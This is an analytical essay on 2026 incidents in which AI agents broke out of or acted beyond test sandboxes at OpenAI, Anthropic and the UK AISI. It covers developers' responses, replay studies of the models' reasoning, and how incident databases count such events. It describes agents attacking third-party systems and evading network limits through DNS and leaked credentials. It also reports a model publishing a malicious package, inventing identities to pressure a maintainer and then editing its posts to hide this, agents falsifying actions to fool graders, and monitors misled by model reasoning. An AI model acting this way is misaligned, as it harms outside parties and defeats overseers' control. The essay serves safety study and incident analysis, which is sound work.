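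OpenAI accepts that the models were misaligned, but calls this an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from other agents. That description is too reassuring, because the problem does not appear to have been limited to hacking tests. The agent that left the first message was looking for a protein database, and the one that had tried to reach the internet four days earlier was filling in a spreadsheet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company has since acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised activity, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

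The attack required both failures, and fixing only one would leave a serious risk. Even if a well-behaved model didn't exploit an insecure sandbox, a later model might. A secure sandbox would contain a model that cheats, but the developer might then release that model to customers, who give it access to real systems.

Letting the run continue was also a failure of judgement, because two weeks before the attack OpenAI's responders had seen agents using Artifactory to get around the network's limits. The company concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

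### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the activity. After the incident, it tested three of them on ExploitGym runs:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk outputs as unsafe.
- Codex, its coding tool, has an optional reviewer, a second model that checks commands needing special permission before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
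- The standing instructions and surrounding software used in Codex reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but the claim is plausible. METR also thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this. If so, an ordinary customer was unlikely to set off a similar attack by accident.

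The claim is less reassuring for hacking tests, because developers run them with the classifiers off. The reviewer and the standing instructions could be more useful there, since they might let an agent attack its assigned target while keeping it away from everything else. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. It would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent supplied the first credentials to all the others.

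### Halting, isolating, monitoring and retraining

After a model-initiated action, the developer must first stop the runs, because an agent that loses one password or network route can look for another. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

The developer also has to remove whatever the agents left behind. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. This was urgent because, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

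OpenAI has also strengthened the isolation around its models. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the physical ones they run on. Two independent sets of network controls surround the virtual machines, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. An agent that defeats one layer should still be unable to reach the internet.

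Monitoring has to cover both what agents do and what they write in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces as it works. In July the agents often wrote openly about their plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says earlier monitoring focused on the uses the company considered riskiest and did not cover all training and testing with tools. In the new system, simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

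OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained falsified actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples it found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from those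 METR received. Either way, a monitor needs records from outside the machine that the agent controls.

Finally, the developer has to change the training that rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe actions at more stages of reinforcement learning, reduce cheating that exploits weak graders, and set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears. It is uncertain whether this will work. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose or how to fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes.

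### The pauses and the November rules

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July escape also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

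The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it did not have permission to use the internet. It found that it could send them through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

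Anyone could use the chatbot, so this was closer to a near miss than a break-in. But it showed that the August repairs had left a way out, and that detecting an escape quickly does little good if nothing then stops the model. OpenAI paused its most capable models again, this time until 1 October.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in industries such as aviation. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment, which the company had tested by having its strongest models try to escape. In these tests, models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated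 between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding such holes in a deliberate test is better than finding them during a training run, but the results also suggest that isolation needs continual testing.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Models are trained offline, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

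That is much faster than the two and a half hours in September, provided the mechanism works when staff need it. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order or an automatic rule takes effect, and in June the staff saw the warning and let the run continue. OpenAI has also arranged for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results, which will affect how much the public learns if the assessors find a problem.

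## Models that attacked real systems in misconfigured tests

The Claude models that entered outside organisations' systems in 2026 could reach the internet because a configuration mistake had left the connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier. Anthropic had incorrectly told each model in its prompt that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries an editor's correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

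Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the capture-the-flag exercises. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet, and neither noticed until July. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, so a model that attacked a third party's server broke no explicit rule. Judging its behaviour therefore depends on what it could tell about whether the server was part of the exercise.

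### The search for incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while assembling records for METR, and one of them included a fourth incident. It took place in January, before the other three, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

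Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four again is a useful check on the search, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it misses one.

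### The four incidents

| Model | What it attacked | Effect | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | It gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information | No. It tried to quit the exercise eight times, but the command did not work |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of user data, and in one run deleted a user's account | No |
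| Claude Mythos 5 | Anyone who installed its malicious package | 15 systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's live database | No. The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | A company whose server was near its target on the network | It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | Yes, after recognising a real company's name |

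Most of the attacks used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords or reading exposed credentials. Mythos 5 used a more inventive one. During its exercise, the model found instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed. If Mythos 5 published one, the company's computers might install it and run its code.

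The model spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was public for less than an hour before PyPI removed it.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the database. The damage was limited mostly because few other people had a reason to install such a new package.

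In at least three of the cases, the model had no permitted way left to succeed. Opus 4.7 had attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 steps without finding the flag. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had broken its own target by giving another machine the same network address. OpenAI's agents had also faced tasks they could not solve, so an impossible task seems to be a common trigger.

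### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The company argued that the models had, perhaps reasonably, trusted a false prompt. It was also cautiously encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

Some of the July evidence already did not fit this well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

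By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The September assessment examined both problems in detail for the three incidents disclosed in July:

- Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on.
- Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude said it believed. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or hidden their actions.

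### Evidence of biased reasoning

The researchers showed each tool result Mythos 5 received during the incident, such as the contents of a web page, to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

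This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, and they didn't have the prompt saying there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that a realistic website was real. But excluding the results on which Mythos 5 took no position raises its figure only to about 1.5%. A careful reader would also have trusted the prompt less as contrary evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

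The research model did run such tests but still reached the wrong conclusion. It labelled 31% of the evidence it gathered as real, while fresh copies of the model labelled 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model decided it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays.

### Re-running the incidents with altered evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers cut a transcript at a chosen step, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. A model's output varies between attempts, so they repeated this many times and counted how often the model still attacked. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses from the outside world.

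#### Mythos 5

In replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. This result is hard to reconcile with the July account, because a model that attacked only out of a mistaken belief should attack less when that belief weakens.

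A blunter message worked better. When the researchers added a line saying the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of replays, however, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made the model stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. The other two incidents showed the same pattern.

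#### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a registration record for a years-old business therefore made no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23% of replays, and in nearly all of those the model only read pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

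Mythos 5 stopped reliably only when told explicitly that its environment was real. Opus 4.7 had already identified its environment as real but needed to be told that it lacked permission.

#### The research model

When researchers replayed the moment at which the research model recognised the company's name, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, although its decision to stop had looked like the most encouraging part of the incident in July. If each later stretch of ten actions had offered the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

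The model was much more likely to stop when its instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty. With that option, it always stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### What a simulated replication can show

Replays start from a transcript in which a model has already gone wrong. To see how often models reach that point on their own, Anthropic built new simulated tests and ran them from the beginning. One was a broken capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Other tests involved ordinary programming work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

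| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking test both did somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The hacking results are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that Anthropic's models are steadily improving. The programming results improve more consistently from older to newer models, but Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank its models precisely.

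The percentages don't predict how often a model would attack a real company. An automated auditor ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks with unclear boundaries in real work.

More runs also cannot show how a model would behave in a real system. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A test that harms nobody has to be fake, so a model that attacks in one may have noticed this and might behave better in a real system. But a model might also attack a real system because it mistakes that system for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

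### Why a model's stated belief is weak evidence

A language model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influences its actions, so the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published the package, almost none were, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

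Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see (27% of the time, compared with 13% in ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

Anthropic also looked for signs of belief in the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns this activity into written descriptions. The model had explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool produced a description in which the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up claims. These methods show that Mythos 5's statements were too inconsistent to settle what it believed, but they don't show that it was lying.

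An automated monitor can make the same mistake Anthropic made in July. One of the company's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### The UK institute's case

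AISI, the UK testing body, also had an incident, but it had given the models internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute routinely did this in hacking tests and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure what a capable attacker might do. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

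The institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The case also resembles OpenAI's in that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used its accounts.

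The edited posts make this case more troubling than the four that Anthropic investigated, in which it found no attempt at concealment. They also make it harder to blame the incident on operational mistakes alone. The institute admits that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and that a faulty prompt in some runs made the task appear unsolvable within its limits. But an agent behaved this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

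Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute rebuilt the test as a simulation. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Other developers' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

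Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that the situation is simulated. That seems right for Mythos 5, whose attacks did not depend reliably on what it wrote about its targets. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

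### Cases at Meta and Google, and METR's review

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The word "breakout" needs the same care as "escape" in the Axios story, because a model that forces its way out of a sandbox requires a different fix from one that uses an open connection.

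Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's analysis. In September the company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR would get wide access to transcripts and could interview employees. METR does not appear to have published any findings as of early December.

METR published a related review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it does not verify the account of the incidents. But Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI case, so other researchers can test its interpretation of the most serious run.

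### Deployed agents that destroy their users' data

An agent can also do unintended damage outside a test, usually to the person using it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The agent reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones so that an agent experimenting in development could not damage live data.

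This was a model-initiated action, but no sandbox failed, because Lemkin had given the agent access to the database. Lemkin was both the user and the victim, so he knew at once which agent was responsible. Companies attacked by a model during someone else's test don't immediately know that.

The programming tests suggest that models push past limits outside hacking exercises too, so checking individual actions is useful for ordinary customers. Claude Code has an optional "auto mode", in which a classifier assesses each action before it runs, unless the user has already allowed that kind of action. Anthropic tested it on the three incidents disclosed in July. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run closely resembled a normal hacking exercise. Such a check would help most when the dangerous action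 looks unusual, but deleting a database can be a routine command, so backups and restricted permissions are still necessary.

### Repairing the test and repairing the model

If the fault is operational, the people who run the test can fix it in weeks. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices. Before each evaluation, the testing firm should verify that the sandbox has no internet access. It should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. During the run, a monitor should end the exercise if the model acts outside the permitted limits.

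Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left the connection open. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" and that turns out to be false, the model has to work out what else is false. Instructions may not be enough in a run of a thousand steps, given how quickly the reminder to Mythos 5 lost its effect. A monitor that can block actions does not depend on the model remembering the rule.

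The UK institute intentionally gave its tests internet access, so it needs a different fix. It now requires staff to justify that access for each evaluation and is adding finer network controls. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

If the fault lies in the model's behaviour, the developer has to change the training. Anthropic uses some deliberately impossible training tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. When it trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such tasks, and it trained one model with them and one without. The company was unsure of the tasks' quality, and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier. The model trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the model trained without the tasks and now calls leaving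 them out a mistake.

A later experiment supports this judgement. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The scores come from simulated tests with the same limitations as the others, and Anthropic has not found a definitive cause of the behaviour.

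Better training also takes effect only in the next model. Selected partners already use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so Anthropic is preparing more containment practices for these partners.

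## Incidents that fit several classes, and how databases count them

For OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face was a model-initiated action, because nobody had told its agents to attack. Other organisations caught up in the attack had different things to fix, and other labels fit what happened to them.

### One attack from four positions

For Hugging Face, the incident was a breach. The company traces the entry to a malicious dataset that ran code through two weaknesses in how the site processed datasets, and it had to fix them regardless of who sent the dataset. A corporate breach, as defined here, is an entry by people, so the incident no longer fit that exact label once OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

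For JFrog, which makes the package server Artifactory, the attack revealed a product flaw. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes previously unknown vulnerabilities in the version that customers run on their own machines. JFrog fixed them and told those customers to upgrade. Artifactory is ordinary software, so the flaw doesn't fit the class perfectly. But AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes an older Artifactory flaw because AI developers use such servers to build and distribute their systems.

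The agents also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts on four other online services. According to OpenAI, they found these credentials in public places. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. None of the five classes covers a leaked password on its own. A leaked password is a failure in the account layer, and the owner fixes it by cancelling the password.

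A customer of the cloud platform Modal was in a similar position, having put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's statement that its own platform "was not compromised in any way". A reader who learned only that the agents had "hacked Modal" would wrongly expect Modal, rather than its customer, to fix the problem.

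### Five days with an unknown attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions, and referred to an "attacker". Platform misuse was the most sensible class on the public evidence until 21 July, when OpenAI said the models were its own.

Hugging Face's label was not careless, because the company had been open about what it didn't know. The label becomes misleading only when someone repeats it later without the date. A reader who still believed it in August would have wrongly assumed that a criminal was responsible and that some vendor could ban their account.

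The working rule is therefore to label each link in the chain, date the label and say who assigned it. For this attack, the main entries would be:

| Link in the chain | Label | Who assigned it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into Hugging Face's servers | Intrusion by agents of unknown origin | Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 |
| The same entry | Action by OpenAI's own models during a test | OpenAI, 21 July |
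| Escape through Artifactory | Unknown flaws in the product, now fixed | JFrog, 27 July |
| Four accounts on other services | Publicly exposed credentials | OpenAI, 28 July |
| Application hosted on Modal | A customer's application left open | Modal, quoted by Axios, 28 July |

Who assigned a label matters because each company sees only part of the chain of events and has a reputation to protect. JFrog, for example, says OpenAI was running a fully patched server less than two days after "the first security event". The agents had been misusing Artifactory since May, so the two-day figure depends on which event JFrog counts as the first.

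it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* notes that the companies also described the flaw differently, with OpenAI referring to a single unknown vulnerability and JFrog to several. At least three Artifactory CVE records published on 27 July credit OpenAI researchers, but neither company had confirmed that these were the flaws the agents used. If labels are dated and attributed, later readers can see both companies' accounts.

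### Cases that fit badly

Some incidents don't fit any of the five classes well. A class can reasonably include a new kind of incident if the same people would fix it in much the same way as others in that class. Otherwise, a new label is more useful.

#### Copying a model by querying it

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of querying their models on a huge scale to distill them without permission.

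Platform misuse usually harms a third party, but the class should be widened to include cases like this, in which the vendor is the victim. The vendor would respond much as it does to other misuse, by finding and closing the accounts, checking who its customers are and warning other vendors. This is not a corporate breach, because the weights stay with the vendor.

Such cases are hard to prove. If someone spreads ten million queries over 20,000 accounts and 50 days, each account sends ten a day, which is fewer than many ordinary users send. The vendor also can't see what happens to the answers. AVID's classification, as reproduced in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), has separate entries for "excessive queries" and "model theft". A vendor can establish excessive queries from its own logs, but to establish model theft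 it needs evidence that somebody trained a model on the answers.

#### Malware posing as an AI tool

Criminals can disguise malware as a popular AI product, for instance through a fake download page for a coding assistant. If the download contains no AI, it works like any other disguised malware. The real vendor can warn customers and ask for the page to be taken down, but it has no model to retrain, software to patch or account to ban. These cases fit none of the five classes and need their own label, such as "impersonation", though a count of attacks on or by AI systems could reasonably leave them out.

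A malicious model or dataset is different because AI software has to open it. Hugging Face's servers ran code from a dataset they should have handled only as data. That step exploited a flaw in Hugging Face's software, which the company could fix. If the software had warned a user that a file contained code and the user had run it anyway, the file would have been ordinary malware.

#### Tampered training data

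Someone who alters a model's training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour, such as ignoring its safeguards whenever a certain phrase appears. If they broke into the vendor's servers to do it, the event is a corporate breach. If they instead published the altered text on a website and waited for the vendor to collect it, the answer to the question about unauthorised access is "no", even though the attack may have succeeded.

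Tampering with a model through public training data would leave a defect in the finished model. This resembles a product flaw, but updating the application would not remove it. The vendor would have to replace the model, as after a break-in that altered its data, and also check its public data sources more carefully. Such tampering needs a new class because the repair is different and different staff carry it out. AVID's classification also has a separate heading for data poisoning.

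Labelling by link is especially useful here because months could pass between the tampering, the training and the first use of the hidden behaviour. At first, the only correct label might be "altered data found, effect unknown".

### What databases count as an incident

Anyone who wants to know how common these events are will probably start with a public incident database. Three of the best known use different definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues compare:

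| Database | What it calls an incident | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Counts them as incidents |
| OECD monitor | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of a list of harms | Records them separately, as "hazards" |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies | A sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that the public learns of and that does harm or might do so | Counts them if they meet the rest of the definition |

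The UK AI Security Institute found no harm from its agents' actions on the live internet during its test. The AI Incident Database lists the test as Incident 1633. Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard, unless the attempt to deceive a software maintainer counts as a harm in itself. AIAAIC could include it as a potential harm, although it is debatable whether a failed attempt amounts to a disruption or a crisis.

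The OECD's hazard category is much wider than "near miss". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so an event can qualify without coming close to causing harm. Hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components.

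### Current totals

In November 2026 the OECD monitor contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards, the newest dated 10 November. An earlier copy of the page, whose newest record was dated 14 September, listed about 17,629. The total grew by about 1,306 in 57 days, or about 23 a day. The methodology page gives an average of 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

The AI Incident Database is about a tenth of that size. Krawczyk and colleagues give 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026. A report is one article or statement about an incident, so the average incident had about four. Incident numbers had reached at least 1836 by the second half of November, according to the database's *Cybersecurity AI systems*, but the numbering is only a rough guide to how many incidents the database contains.

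People sometimes mistake the number of reports for the number of events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, for example, covers the Hugging Face attack as one incident with 12 reports. It names OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the two harmed parties. It omits JFrog, the owners of the four accounts and Modal's customer, so even this carefully edited record covers only some of the parties involved. The editor's dated notes do record the five-day gap between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission.

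Adding up reports can also count the same article more than once. Anthropic disclosed three Claude incidents together in July, and each has its own record with 16 reports. Because of the joint announcement, many of the 48 reports are probably the same articles attached to each record.

The number of incidents depends on how editors divide events. The AI Incident Database has four records for the four Claude cases, but one for Google's Gemini, which entered three companies' systems. It also has one record for the UK institute's test, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions over ten runs. Counting by victim, run or model would give different totals. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people through separate deployments, is one incident or many.

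The database dates the first three Claude cases 30 July and the fourth 9 September, the days Anthropic disclosed them. The fourth happened in January, so a chart based on these dates would show it eight months late.

### How the OECD monitor labelled the Claude incidents

The OECD monitor works automatically. A news service groups articles into events, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. They also classify the individual articles, and if most of the articles' labels differ from the event's, the event's label changes. Another model then uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the summary and assign the types of harm.

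Two OECD records cover only the Claude tests. Both classify them as an AI incident, but they differ on the cause and some of the harms. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated 30 July, attributes the harm to the "use" of the models and lists harm to rights and reputations. The other attributes it to a "malfunction" and lists economic and reputational harm.

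"Malfunction" is a poor label for the cause given, a misconfigured test environment. People misconfigured it, and the model would have worked the same way in a sealed sandbox. Neither label would help a reader find the separate problem that Anthropic later identified in the models' reasoning. Someone who searched the monitor for AI malfunctions would find one record of these tests and miss the other.

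Three August records mix the Claude tests with other cases:

- OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), dated 5 August, combines events involving Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), dated 10 August, adds the Chinese company Moonshot and the attack on Hugging Face.
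- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated 23 August, covers OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic again because Alabama had opened an investigation.

Hugging Face had already appeared in three July records. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July, gives the cause as "malfunction or misuse", which was appropriately cautious at the time. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gave the cause as a malfunction and counted the attack as disruption of critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from 28 July, names the system as ChatGPT and lists four other platforms as breached. However, OpenAI had reported access to four accounts, with no sign of wider damage to the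 services that hosted them.

### What this does to trends

The OECD monitor can count one long-running story as several events. It adds new articles to an event for four days, and according to its methodology page, later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The software looks for similar records and merges them, but the Hugging Face attack still appears in at least five. A breach followed by investigations and lawsuits may also get several records, so a rise in the monitor's total could come from longer coverage rather than more incidents.

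The AI Incident Database has the opposite bias. Its editors group events that share a cause, harm and system as "variants" of the first one. This avoids duplicates, but if the same failure began to happen ten times as often, the database's incident count might barely change.

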